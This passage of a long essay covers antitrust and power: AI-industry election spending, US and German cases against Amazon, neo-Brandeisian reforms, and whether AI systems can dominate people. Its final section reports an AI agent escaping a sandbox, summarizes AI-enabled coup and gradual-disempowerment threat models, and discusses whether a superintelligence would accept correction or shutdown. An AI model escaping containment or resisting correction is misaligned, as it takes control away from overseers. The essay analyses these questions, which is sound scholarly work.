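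Yet separate companies may want different things. After the courts split up AT&T's telephone monopoly in 1984, the long-distance company and the regional ones spent a decade lobbying against each other over who could enter whose market. The two AI networks also opposed each other in New York, where Public First spent nearly twice as much defending Bores as Leading the Future spent attacking him. A single AI company would have had no reason to pay for both sides. As a result, voters heard a real argument about AI rules, although people with large stakes in the industry paid for much of it.

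Company size explains only part of the spending. Nvidia was already one of the world's most valuable companies in 2024, when it spent $640,000 on lobbying. Its spending jumped to $4.95 million as the fight over chip exports grew. ByteDance's spending peaked when Congress was about to force a sale. This pattern fits Zingales's third step, in which companies pay for influence because they have something to lose, better than it fits a rule that big companies dominate politics. The merger study gives the best estimate of what consolidation adds, 15 to 35 per cent, which is modest beside these differences.

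Personal wealth matters at least as much as company money, and breaking up a company does little to reduce it. Andreessen, Horowitz, Larsen and Draper gave their own money, and Musk spent more than $250 million of his on the 2024 elections. John D. Rockefeller grew richer after the courts broke up Standard Oil, because he kept his shares in all the resulting companies and their price rose. For anyone worried mainly about the buying of elections, limits on donations are a better place to start, though the Supreme Court has made them hard to pass.

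The case for breaking up a company is much stronger where its power comes from a lack of competitors. NASA could have ignored Musk's threat if it had been able to use another company's spacecraft, and Meta's choice of what voters see would matter less if voters got their news from ten networks.

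## Amazon and the revival of antitrust aimed at power

By the mid-2010s Amazon dominated American online retail, and hardly anyone accused it of charging too much. In 2013 it sold more than its next twelve online competitors combined. It had lost money in each of its first seven years, largely because it spent heavily on growth and kept prices down. In *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox*, a title that played on Bork's *The Antitrust Paradox*, Lina Khan (2016) tried to explain how such a company could still be a threat. She argued that officials who judged competition by prices, as the Chicago School had taught them to, would miss a company that gained power by keeping prices low. Khan was a law student at the time and became chair of the FTC five years later.

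### How a cheap shop gains power

Chicago economists had followed McGee in thinking that selling below cost to ruin a rival was rarely profitable. Khan replied that size is an advantage in online markets. Shoppers go where the reviews and the sellers are, and a company with more customers learns more about what people want, so whoever gets ahead tends to stay ahead. Investors who understand this will fund years of losses. When Khan wrote, Amazon's best annual profit had been less than 1 per cent of its sales, yet its shares traded at more than 900 times earnings. Venture capitalists told reporters that they did not want to fund a competitor to its delivery network.

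One of Khan's main examples is Quidsi, which ran Diapers.com. After Quidsi turned down an offer from Amazon, Amazon cut its diaper prices by up to 30 per cent and was soon on course to lose $100 million on diapers in three months. Quidsi's owners sold to Amazon in 2010 for about $545 million. Malcolm Burns had found a similar pattern in tobacco, where price wars made rivals cheaper to buy. But parents could still buy diapers at Walmart, and nobody has shown that Amazon ever earned its losses back. A lawsuit would probably have failed, because since 1993 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to show that a company was likely to recoup such losses. Khan wanted judges to drop that requirement.

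Her stronger evidence concerns the merchants who sell through Amazon's Marketplace. By 2015 more than two million of them were paying fees of 6 to 50 per cent of their sales, and Amazon competed with many of them. One merchant sold up to 100 a day of a stuffed animal that doubles as a pillow, the Pillow Pet. Just before the holiday season Amazon began to sell the same product at the same price, with better placement on the site, and the merchant's sales fell to 20 a day. Amazon could also see what shoppers searched for, what they left in their baskets and what their mouse hovered over. Another merchant told a reporter that nobody could sell in volume online without Amazon, and that Amazon was also every seller's main competitor.

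No shopper paid more for a Pillow Pet, so nothing was wrong under a price test. The marketplace owner in the invented town had never used the power to push a seller down the search results. In Khan's examples, a company does use that power, so they don't quite test whether unused power is wrong in itself.

She also claimed that Congress had meant to limit power all along. Prices in the United States were stable or falling in the years before the Sherman Act, so she doubted that high prices alone had made the public angry. This somewhat supports Deutscher's thesis, but a falling price level doesn't show that people thought the price of sugar was fair, and some senators she quotes called the trusts' profits "extortion" and "robbery". Her best evidence is from 1948, when Justice William Douglas wrote that people's fortunes should not depend on "the emotional stability of a few self-appointed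 men". This is close to Pettit's view, but Douglas was writing in dissent.

Khan offered two ways forward. One was to restore competition, with two new rules:

- If a platform with more than about 40 per cent of a market sold below cost, courts would presume that it was trying to destroy its rivals. Officials would measure the share locally, so a ride-hailing company with 35 per cent of the country but 75 per cent of Nashville would count as dominant in Nashville. The company could still defend itself by giving a good business reason.
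- A dominant platform could not compete with the businesses that depended on it. Amazon would have to separate its own shop from its Marketplace. American law has long kept banks out of most other businesses for a similar reason, since a bank that owned a shoe factory might refuse to lend to other shoemakers.

The other option was to accept that platforms like Amazon are natural monopolies and regulate them like railroads or power companies, requiring them to serve everyone on fair and equal terms.

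Splitting Marketplace from Amazon would remove Amazon's reason to copy a seller's product, but the new Marketplace company could still expel the seller or raise her fees. A duty of equal treatment would protect her from more of these harms. But a regulator would have to enforce it, and Henry Simons had lost faith in regulated private monopoly from watching the best American regulator oversee the railroads.

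### Wu and the neo-Brandeisians

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, had proposed a similar separation for information companies in 2010. In *The Curse of Bigness* (2018), which borrows its title from Brandeis, he argued that concentrated industry produces inequality and then political extremism. His use of interwar Germany as a warning revived a 1940s theory that later historians mostly consider overstated. His policy programme was more careful. It included a ban on mergers that leave fewer than four major firms in an industry, a public say in merger decisions, investigations of whole markets on the British model, and lawsuits to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. He also wanted judges to replace the consumer welfare test with the question of whether a company's conduct was part of competing or a way to suppress competition.

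Opponents called the movement "hipster antitrust", while its members preferred "neo-Brandeisian". The legal scholar K. Sabeel Rahman, who had written with Khan, explicitly tied the movement to republican theory in *Democracy Against Domination* (2017), but most of the others referred to "power" without defining it.

President Joe Biden appointed them in 2021. Wu went to the White House and helped write an executive order with 72 measures on competition, Khan took over the FTC, and Jonathan Kanter, a lawyer who had represented critics of Google, took over the Justice Department's antitrust division. Their boldest effort, the FTC's ban on non-compete clauses, never took effect.

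Their most durable work was the merger guidelines that the two agencies issued in December 2023. Guidelines don't bind judges, but companies can see from them which mergers officials will presume to be illegal. Officials measure concentration with an index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of the market. Under the 2010 guidelines, they presumed harm if a merger left the index above 2,500 and raised it by more than 200. The new guidelines lowered these thresholds to 1,800 and 100, and added a presumption against any merger that raised the index by more than 100 and left the merged firm with more than 30 per cent of the market.

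| Merger | Index afterwards | Increase | Presumed illegal in 2010? | In 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of ten equal firms | 1,200 | 200 | No | No |
| Two of six equal firms | 2,222 | 556 | No | Yes |
| Two of five equal firms | 2,800 | 800 | Yes | Yes |
| A firm with 28% buys one with 3%; the rest have 1% each | 1,030 | 168 | No | Yes |

The figures 1,800 and 100 dated from guidelines issued in 1982 under President Ronald Reagan. The changes were mostly in the text, under which officials were to consider workers as well as shoppers and to worry about industries that were steadily consolidating.

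In court the neo-Brandeisians did best when they stayed close to older arguments. The FTC failed to stop Microsoft from buying the games company Activision. It did stop the supermarket chains Kroger and Albertsons from merging in December 2024, but the judge based her ruling on the harm to shoppers, not on the agency's further claim about unionised workers. Kanter's division had more success with a claim about sellers in 2022, when it blocked Penguin Random House from buying Simon & Schuster because the merged publisher would have had about half the market for the books with the largest advances and could have paid their authors less. Judges could handle that claim easily because it still concerned a price, the author's advance.

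### What the government says Amazon did

On 26 September 2023 the FTC and 17 states sued Amazon. The FTC (2023) said the company broke the law "not because it is big" but because it kept competitors from growing. *FTC “Prime” Time*, a summary by the law firm Vinson & Elkins, lists two markets that the FTC and the states accuse Amazon of monopolising, one for "online superstores", where people shop, and one for the marketplace services that merchants buy.

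The main accusation concerns the Buy Box, the panel from which most shoppers buy. Rhodes (2026) reports in *Price Fixing* that the FTC claims Amazon's contracts barred sellers from offering lower prices elsewhere until 2019, and that since 2015 its software has removed a seller's offer from the Buy Box when it finds a lower price on another site.

Suppose a seller needs $55 for each lamp. Selling it on Amazon costs her $45 in commission, advertising, storage and delivery, so she charges $100. A rival site would provide the same services for $30, and she could sell the lamp there for $85. But if she does, Amazon removes her lamp from the Buy Box. If most of her customers are on Amazon, she will charge $100 on both sites. Shoppers on the rival site then pay $15 more than they need to, and the site's lower fees win it no customers, so Amazon has little reason to cut its own fees.

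The FTC also says that Amazon made it hard for sellers to qualify for Prime, its fast-delivery programme, unless they paid for its warehouses and delivery. The FTC's *Complaint* says Amazon now takes close to half of every dollar from the typical seller who uses these services, and quotes one seller as saying, "we have nowhere else to go and Amazon knows it."

Pettit would call that domination, but in the lawsuit the remark serves as evidence of monopoly power. The harm the FTC alleges is mostly high prices, which it says cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year. The Milken Institute's *Tech Regulation Tracker* observed that this focus suits courts that think in terms of consumer welfare. The suit does not accuse Amazon of predatory pricing, a main theme of Khan's article. She had worried then that Amazon's prices were dangerously low, whereas the suit she brought seven years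 later objects to high ones. These positions are compatible because a company may cut prices to gain power and raise them once it has it. But Khan evidently decided not to ask judges to protect sellers from dependence as such, though she wanted them to.

Amazon says its pricing rules protect customers' trust. Both sides filed their last big pretrial answers on 25 November 2026, and Judge John Chun will hear the case in Seattle without a jury, starting on 29 March 2027. That date may still be delayed because a California judge cannot start another trial against Amazon in January as planned, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*. Knox (2026) reports in *Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing* that sellers complain Amazon's fees and policies have become worse since the suit began.

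### Google, Meta and the change of president

The government's two most advanced cases against technology companies began in 2020, under President Trump and before Khan or Kanter took office. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally kept its monopoly in internet search, partly by paying Apple and others more than $26 billion in a single year to make it the default search engine. Because users don't pay for search, he looked at what Google could charge advertisers. In September 2025 Mehta refused the government's request to make Google sell its browser, Chrome, and instead restricted the payment deals and ordered Google to share some of its data with competitors. In April 2025 a second judge found, in a case that Kanter had brought, that Google had also monopolised parts of the online advertising market.

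The FTC lost its case against Meta, in which it argued that Facebook had bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 to avoid competing with them. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg held that the agency had to prove that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling, and that it had not done so because people now moved freely between Meta's apps, TikTok and YouTube. On appeal Meta says friends' posts make up less than 15 per cent of what people see in Facebook's news feed and 5 per cent on Instagram (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). In October 2026 the FTC asked the appeals court to reinstate the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

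The ruling fits Aaron Director's view that competition wears monopolies down, since TikTok did emerge as a rival to Meta. But Meta had owned Instagram for more than eight years before the government sued, and for thirteen before the judge ruled. TikTok's later success did not help a developer who depended on Facebook in 2015.

Trump's second administration kept more of the neo-Brandeisian programme than most people expected. Andrew Ferguson, the new FTC chair, left the 2023 merger guidelines in force in February 2025 because he thought companies needed stable rules, and the agency continued its cases against Amazon and Meta. On 31 August 2026, with 22 states from both parties, it sued Amazon again, alleging that the company had secretly overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion (Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*). Amazon (2026) answered that the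 complaint cites no evidence of higher consumer prices. It also said advertisers had lost nothing, since the inflation-adjusted average cost of a click was flat from 2019 to 2024. The point about consumer prices is a defence only if harm to consumers is what matters, rather than harm to advertisers.

The new administration did drop the non-compete rule, a price-discrimination case against PepsiCo and Biden's executive order. It also put merger review to a new use in June 2025, when the FTC let two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, merge on condition that they not steer clients' advertising away from publishers because of the publishers' politics. The FTC's stated concern was collusion among agencies. Conservatives had complained for years that advertisers were boycotting their media.

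### Brown Shoe, Von's Grocery and the rule of law

The Omnicom condition is the sort of outcome that critics of the neo-Brandeisians had predicted. They argue that people should be able to know in advance what a law forbids, and that "power" is too vague for this because every firm has some and there is no unit for measuring it. If officials must also protect small shops, workers, democracy and low prices, these aims will conflict in most cases, with no agreed way to weigh them against each other. A merger might cut grocery bills by 3 per cent and close forty family shops, and a judge could give good reasons for either allowing or forbidding it. That discretion leaves judges and officials free to help friends. Companies will spend money to win their favour, weak competitors will ask officials to sue stronger ones, and the best-connected firms will benefit from a law that was supposed to restrain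 them.

Critics support this with two Supreme Court cases. In Brown Shoe (1962) the Court blocked a merger between Brown, which made about 4 per cent of America's shoes, and Kinney, which made 0.5 per cent and ran a chain of family shoe shops. The merged company would have controlled 7.2 per cent of the country's shoe shops, or 2.3 per cent of all outlets that sold shoes. Chief Justice Earl Warren treated its ability to undercut independent shops as a reason to block the merger. He accepted that "occasional higher costs and prices" might follow and said Congress had decided in favour of decentralisation.

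In Von's Grocery (1966) the Court forbade a merger of two Los Angeles supermarket chains that together had 7.5 per cent of the city's grocery sales. Justice Hugo Black relied on the fall in the number of people who owned a single grocery store there, from 5,365 in 1950 to 3,818 in 1961, and hardly considered the chains' customers. Justice Potter Stewart complained in dissent that the only consistency he could find in merger cases was that "the Government always wins".

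Brown Shoe is excellent evidence for Deutscher, because the court expressly accepted higher prices for the sake of dispersed ownership. Bork thought the opinion had a good claim to be the worst antitrust essay ever written. He argued that companies could not know in advance how a judge would weigh shopkeepers against shoppers. Critics usually leave out that in 32 cities Brown and Kinney together sold more than a fifth of women's shoes, so some of the harm could have been ordinary harm to competition. Von's Grocery has fewer defenders. The merging firms had a combined share of 7.5 per cent, so the merger would have raised the concentration index by 28 points at most, and even the 2023 guidelines would not presume it illegal.

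Herbert Hovenkamp, probably the most cited antitrust scholar in America and not a follower of Bork, made a related complaint in 2018, arguing that the neo-Brandeisian movement lacked a usable test and that poor people would be hurt most by an attack on low prices. Elyse Dorsey, Jan Rybnicek and Joshua Wright, a former FTC commissioner, focused on capture in an article the same year. Using public choice theory, which treats officials and lobbyists as people pursuing their own interests, they argued that the consumer welfare standard had limited what interest groups could hope to get from antitrust.

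Evidence for this comes from the years when officials had more goals to choose from. Roger Faith, Donald Leavens and Robert Tollison (1982) studied FTC cases from 1961 to 1979 and found that the agency was more likely to dismiss a case if the company was based in the district of a congressman on a committee that oversaw the agency. In 1971 President Richard Nixon ordered the Justice Department to drop an appeal against the conglomerate ITT, as his tapes later showed.

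Republicans should take this objection especially seriously, since an official who can ruin a company at will has arbitrary power over it. Eucken also distrusted officials who decide case by case what counts as abuse, but he wanted strict rules against private power, while Bork wanted fewer rules.

### Is the price test any clearer?

The neo-Brandeisians reply that the consumer welfare standard is vague too. Lawyers still disagree about whether it counts the gains of a firm's owners, as Bork's version did, and the answer can decide whether a judge allows a merger. Predicting prices is also hard. When the Justice Department tried to stop AT&T from buying Time Warner in 2018, its economist forecast that the average subscriber would pay about 45 cents more a month, the companies' economist predicted no such increase, and the judge sided with the companies. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner,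 and Khan argued in a 2020 article that such disputes between experts are slow and expensive and give everyone else little idea what the law requires. They wanted the FTC to write clear rules instead.

A market-share threshold would be easier to follow, and the Supreme Court set one a year after Brown Shoe. In a case about two Philadelphia banks, it held that a merger producing a firm with 30 per cent of the market was presumptively illegal, partly to spare judges from weighing masses of economic evidence. But someone still has to define the market. The FTC put Meta's share well above any such threshold in a market for "personal social networking", and lost once the judge included TikTok and YouTube in that market. Khan's 40 per cent limit would have had the same problem.

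The neo-Brandeisians didn't always follow their own advice either. In November 2022 Khan's FTC issued a statement on unfair methods of competition, which it said included conduct that was "coercive, exploitative, collusive, abusive, deceptive, predatory". Commissioner Christine Wilson, who dissented, was right to compare the approach to "I know it when I see it", a judge's famous attempt to define pornography.

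They are less convincing when they suggest that a price standard prevents favouritism. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise from buying Juniper, another maker of networking equipment, for $14 billion. It was a conventional case about a market with few sellers. The department settled in June, days before the trial. Roger Alford, a senior antitrust official whom the department dismissed in July, said that lobbyists close to the administration had obtained the settlement. The department said it had settled on the merits. Prosecutors can decline to pursue a case under any standard, so favouritism does not depend on broader goals such as protecting democracy or small business. A clear standard can still make a suspicious settlement easier to recognise.

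### Laws that apply because of a firm's position

Europe has gone furthest in replacing arguments about conduct with rules for firms of a certain size or position. Congress considered similar rules. A 2021 House bill would have enacted Khan's proposal to ban platforms from competing with their own users, and a Senate bill would have stopped them from favouring their own products, but neither reached a floor vote.

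| | American suit | EU Digital Markets Act | German Act, section 19a |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a firm under the rules | Proof of monopoly power in a defined market, and of conduct that shuts out rivals | Sales in the EU of €7.5 billion a year or a stock market value of €75 billion, plus 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year | A finding by the Cartel Office that the firm has "paramount significance" for competition across markets |
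| What follows | Whatever remedy the judge orders | A fixed list of duties, and fines of up to 10% of worldwide sales | The Cartel Office may forbid listed practices unless the firm justifies them |
| Amazon | Sued in September 2023; trial due in March 2027 | Listed in September 2023; duties from March 2024 | Finding in July 2022; first ban in February 2026 |

The Digital Markets Act avoids most of the argument over how to define the market because it identifies the firms it covers, called "gatekeepers", mainly by numerical thresholds. Its duties cover much of what Khan criticized. A gatekeeper may not use sellers' private data to compete with them, rank its own products above theirs, or stop them from charging less elsewhere. The last prohibition has applied to Amazon in Europe since March 2024, while in 2027 the FTC must persuade Judge Chun to condemn a similar practice.

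Enforcement has been slower than the list suggests. The Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in April 2025, far below the maximum, and the White House called the fines extortion. The Commission also accepted Apple's argument that iMessage should stay off the list although it had enough users, and it removed Facebook Marketplace in 2025 because too few businesses used it. In November 2025 it began to examine whether Amazon's cloud business should be a gatekeeper even though it fell short of the numerical thresholds. The thresholds therefore decide most cases, but officials still have discretion over the rest and over how strictly to enforce the rules.

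Section 19a, in force since January 2021, has no numerical threshold and looks much more like a test of power. In *Beschluss KVB 56/22* (2024), Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, upheld the finding against Amazon. The decision defines paramount significance as advantages of size and resources, together with a central strategic position, that let a firm strongly influence other firms' business or keep expanding into new markets. The firm need not have harmed competition or even created a concrete danger of doing so. Amazon argued that sellers had many other ways to reach customers, including their own websites. The court replied that, for sellers, these were no substitute for an online marketplace, and noted that Amazon collected over 70 per cent of the fees that fifteen German marketplaces earned.

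The Amazon ruling is the best answer so far to the claim that courts cannot use power as a standard. The judges relied on Amazon's ability to influence others, whether or not it had used it, which is a reason Pettit would recognise. But Amazon is one of the largest companies in the world, so the answer was never in much doubt. The finding also lasts only five years from the date it became final.

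The Cartel Office then took up Amazon's price controls. A critical blog post, Wolters Kluwer's *A Bee in the Bundeskartellamt’s Bonnet*, explains how they worked in Germany. If Amazon's software classified a seller's price as a mistake, it removed the offer. If the price looked excessive, or was higher than in other shops, the offer lost its place in the Featured Offer, the new name for the Buy Box. Sellers usually cannot work out how Amazon calculates the limits (Schebitz (2026), *BGH verhandelt über Preiskontrollen bei Amazon*). On 5 February 2026 the Office banned the controls except in extreme cases such as usury, and ordered Amazon to pay €59 million, the amount it estimated the company had earned from them (Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Told to Drop Price Policy, Pay $70 Million in Germany* (2026)).

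The German complaint is nearly the reverse of the American one, although the software does much the same thing. The lamp seller who charges $100 on Amazon and $85 elsewhere can keep her place in the Buy Box by raising the other price to $100, which is what the FTC objects to. Or she can cut her Amazon price to $85, which leaves her $40 when she needs $55. The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's cartel office, worries that sellers in this position cannot cover their costs and will have to leave. It explained in 2025 that it also fears other shops will stop offering lower prices if Amazon always matches the lowest one.

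An American court would want to know how the German ban affects shoppers, and the blog post argues that it will show them more expensive offers. That may well be true in the short run. The Office answers that Amazon could bring prices down by cutting its fees, but its case doesn't depend on this, because it also holds that sellers who bear the risk should set their own prices. A republican might have preferred a milder remedy, in which Amazon published its price limits and an outside panel heard appeals, since that would have checked Amazon's power and kept some of the benefit to shoppers.

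The process has been slow. More than three years passed between the finding against Amazon and the ban, and the Bundesgerichtshof will hear Amazon's appeal on 26 January 2027, six years after section 19a came into force. The American case, which began after the German one, will reach trial two months later. Laws triggered by a firm's position let officials act without proving dominance again each time, but so far this has not saved much time on anything Amazon wanted to contest.

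The invented town's marketplace, with 180 sellers, would fall far below every threshold in the Digital Markets Act, though its sellers depend on it more completely than most merchants depend on Amazon. German law covers such cases with an older rule, section 20, which protects firms that rely on a particular supplier or buyer and have no reasonable alternative, even if the stronger firm is small.

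Some of the most useful protections for sellers have come from ordinary cases and modest demands. Until 2019 Amazon's terms let it close a seller's account immediately and without giving a reason, like the owner in the invented town. The Cartel Office opened an abuse case, and Amazon agreed to give reasons and 30 days' notice before ending a contract in the normal way, on all its marketplaces worldwide. In 2021 Hovenkamp went further and suggested keeping Amazon whole but handing Marketplace decisions to a board that includes its merchants, which would give them the voice that Anderson wants for workers.

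Germany has meanwhile recovered a power that Erhard's officials gave up in the 1950s. Section 32f, which parliament added in 2023, lets the Cartel Office act against a lasting distortion of competition after studying an industry, even if no firm has broken the law. As a last resort, the Office can break up a dominant company. Writing for a group that campaigns against monopolies, Bank (2026) complains in *The Bundeskartellamt must finally make use of its new powers to intervene* that the Office has hardly used section 32f.

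## Powerful AI systems and the question of who can dominate

Amazon's software can take away a seller's place in the Buy Box without a manager reviewing her case. The German judges still attributed this power to Amazon, and nobody has accused the software of dominating sellers. It is less obvious who holds the power when a system works out for itself how to reach a goal and then carries out the plan. On Pettit's definition, only an agent that can interfere with people's choices at will can dominate them, so whether such a system can dominate anyone depends partly on whether it counts as an agent.

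### What a dominator has to be

The philosopher Christian List and Pettit set a low bar in their book *Group Agency* (2011). An agent, on their account, has

1. some representation of how things are,
2. some goal for how things should be, and
3. the capacity to act on both, so that it intervenes when the world does not match the goal.

Their example of a minimal agent is a small robot that moves around a table, finds fallen cylinders and stands them up. It meets all three conditions whether or not it feels anything.

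A corporation meets them too, through its accounts, its targets and its managers. List and Pettit think "the company decided" means more than that most of its directors did. Suppose the marketplace in the invented town has three directors, and its policy is to expel a seller if she broke a rule and the rule is important, and otherwise to keep her.

| | Did she break the rule? | Is the rule important? | Expel her? |
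|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The company cannot hold all three majority views and follow its own policy. It can expel her against the wishes of two directors, or keep her and give up a finding that most of them accept. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that every voting rule that treats all members and all questions alike produces such contradictions for some combinations of views. To be consistent, a company will sometimes have to take a position that most of its directors reject, which makes it reasonable to speak of the company's own will.

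In his 2026 paper Pettit adds that a dominator must know about its power. Hostile racists in a café dominate a customer only if each of them knows that the others would back him up. An owner who wrote an expulsion clause meets this condition, but a company may hold customer records that it could use for blackmail without anybody there having realised it. In Pettit's view, the company does not yet dominate those customers. He distinguishes an agent that can already interfere, which dominates however unlikely it is to do so, from the possibility that such an agent will one day appear, which matters only as much as it is probable. This seems lenient towards careless companies, though the customers have good reason to want the records deleted either way.

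Kolodny, in *The Pecking Order* (2023), objects to subordination instead. As Pettit reports his view, one person subordinates another by having greater power or unearned status that shows in how they deal with each other, for example when the stronger one exploits the advantage or the weaker one feels afraid or grateful. Kolodny thinks this can happen only between individual people, and that ranking a person below a collective body is "a kind of category mistake". So a seller can be subordinate to the people who run a marketplace company, but not to the company itself.

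Kolodny's view that the main complaint is subordination to another person fits a family firm better than a big one. If forty clerks each apply a rule that none of them wrote, someone who depends on the company is just as dependent, but it is hard to identify which person she is subordinate to. More strangely, on this view, people could not complain of subordination to a machine that gave them orders without being accountable to anyone, although they could if a human being did the same. Kolodny allows that exposure to an alien power may be objectionable in itself, but he considers it the lesser complaint.

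Under List and Pettit's conditions, an AI system qualifies as an agent more easily than a corporation does, since even the robot with the cylinders qualifies. Pettit's recent paper distinguishes agents that only follow ready-made plans, like lifesavers with a drill for each emergency, from agents that make plans for situations nobody listed in advance, like a town council. A bank's fraud filter is like the lifesavers, while a system that takes on a software project and works out the steps itself is more like the council. Either sort could dominate someone, as Pettit's lifesavers would if they had unlimited power to decide who may swim.

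The knowledge condition rules out more systems. The fraud filter has no representation of its power over the customer whose card it blocks, so the bank dominates her, if anyone does. A system that keeps track of which passwords it holds and what they open comes much closer to meeting the condition. Pettit's account of agency does not mention consciousness, though some philosophers would say that only a conscious being can know anything.

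### Power through AI, power held by AI, and dependence on it

An agent with power may still be carrying out someone else's will. Kolodny's test, which he applies to an example of three kindly slave masters, is to change one party's will while holding everyone else's fixed. This helps to distinguish such an agent from one acting on its own will.

| Case | Whose change of mind would change the outcome? | Who dominates? |
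|---|---|---|
| A company or state uses an AI system to decide about people | The company's or the state's | The company or the state |
| Nobody can correct an AI system or switch it off | The system's | The system |
| Many organisations come to rely on AI, and people lose their influence | No single party's | Nobody |

Nearly all the real examples are in the top row. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime, if they were warned about its limits. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that COMPAS was a simple statistical model and that later research found it predicted no better than untrained volunteers. Defendants could not examine the formula because the developer claimed it as a trade secret. The court and the developer had the power, and either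 could have changed what happened.

In *Machine Learning and Power Relations* (2023), Jonne Maas argues that people affected by such predictions depend on both the developers and the organisations that use the system, and that this dependence is domination as long as neither has to answer to them. She recommends outside audits and systems designed so that people can contest their results. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues more generally that good results do not justify power unless its holder also uses proper procedures and has the authority to use it, and that ordinary competent members of the community must be able to tell whether these conditions are met. A company that relies on a system it cannot explain fails this requirement even if the system's decisions are excellent.

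AI could also increase the power of a few people over everyone else. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that seizing a state has required the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems did that work and obeyed one leader, this check would disappear. Pettit's reply to Simpson relied on the same obstacle, the number of people who would have to turn against someone.

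No AI system clearly belongs in the middle row yet. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed training environment. The escape shows that a system can act against its developer's wishes. But OpenAI could still stop the work, so the company's decisions still mattered.

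*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) warns that people could lose influence even if no AI system ever sought power. States and companies serve ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that pressure would weaken if AI supplied the labour and the revenue. On Pettit's account, nobody dominates people who lose influence in this way, because domination requires an agent. He still thinks they have a complaint, which they can address to the state as a bystander able to put things right. One of his examples is a new technology that makes hard-earned skills worthless. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that the state may no longer need the people who complain.

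### Would a kind superintelligence leave people free?

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky remarked that, if we are lucky, machines might decide to keep us as pets. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in a 2023 article, "Friendly AI will still be our master", that this would be a bad outcome even if the machines were kind. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out his argument about a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, roughly like this:

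1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate us, because it could interfere in our choices whenever it liked.
4. So we should not want one to exist.

Sparrow considers several ways out of step 3. The system might interfere only for people's good, but then it would be a benevolent dictator. It might ask people what they want and listen to them. Sparrow says governments do this too, but citizens are free only because they could overthrow a government that stopped listening, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Designers might make the system unable to want to harm anyone. Sparrow doubts that they could do this, and also that a system with such limits would be a real agent. Luck gives a good answer to the last doubt, which is that most people cannot form a desire to torture a child for fun, yet they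 are still agents.

Luck then applies the argument to God. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's definition of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Such a God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow him or look him in the eye as an equal. If Sparrow is right, it seems that we should hope God does not exist. Some people would accept that conclusion. The atheist writer Christopher Hitchens, for example, compared heaven to North Korea. Luck expects most believers, and others who would like God to exist, to reject one of the premises instead.

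Luck rejects the first with a story about two futures. In both, people use a superintelligence to live in luxury, grow corrupt, and decide to attack every civilisation in the galaxy that might threaten them. In one future the system cannot act against human interests and the attack goes ahead, while in the other it can, and it stops them. Luck thinks the second future is better, and concludes that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone being able to stop us for the right reasons. He cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents unavoidably dominate their children and should do so as little as they can.

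The story shows that a power to stop people can be good. Republicans accept this, since police and courts have such a power. But Luck does not consider a system that may stop people only on grounds that others can contest. He could reply that every human in his story is corrupt, so any human panel would have approved the attack. However, the panel could include members of the other civilisations.

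God is also a more reliable master than a machine would be, because on Swinburne's definition God's goodness cannot fail, while an AI system's friendliness would come from training that might have gone wrong or might wear off. Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent.

Sparrow and Luck agree that unused power is enough for domination, but disagree about whether domination is always bad. Sparrow thinks such power is a loss of freedom however good its holder is. Luck thinks a good enough holder makes the loss worth accepting, so the remaining worry is that the holder may not be good. That brings him near Carter and Kramer, who think unused power matters only through its effects and the likelihood of interference. Sparrow has the better argument about people's position under such power, but his standard is very demanding. Citizens could not easily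 overthrow a government with a loyal modern army either, yet most people under such governments are much freer than pets.

### Exit, rivals, appeal and removal

The usual remedies for private power all work, at least in principle, against a company that uses AI. Customers can switch to another chatbot, courts can order audits, and shareholders can dismiss managers. These remedies work less well if the AI system itself, rather than the company, dominates people.

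Nobody could leave a world that contained a superintelligence, just as nobody can avoid living under some state. Pettit argues that people's inability to escape states is a result of history and not a sign of any particular state's power. A company that built a superintelligence could not use this defence, because it could have chosen not to build it.

Rival AI systems might hold one another in check, and Rost thinks any workable arrangement would need several. But rivals would do people little good if they acted together or if similar training gave them the same flaws. Even real rivals might protect people only as rival lords protected peasants. Smith's craftsman was safe because his customers needed his buckles, and it is unclear what a superintelligence would need from people.

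An appeal requires a forum that can judge the reasons on each side. Rost distinguishes reasoning that outsiders cannot see, as with COMPAS, from reasoning they could not follow even if they saw all of it. Better tools and disclosure laws can deal with a hidden formula, but they do not help if the system's advantage comes from steps no human mind can take.

Switching off an AI system corresponds to removing a ruler from office. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. Rost lists ways a superintelligence might be corrigible. Its training might have given it the right values, it might conclude by its own reasoning that accepting correction is wise, or its design might make resistance impossible. A system might also be too weak to resist, but then it would not be a superintelligence. In the first two cases, people rely on the system's goodwill, as Nora relies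 on Torvald's. A republican could accept only a system that is too weak to resist or whose design rules out resistance, and nobody has shown that such a design works for a superintelligence.

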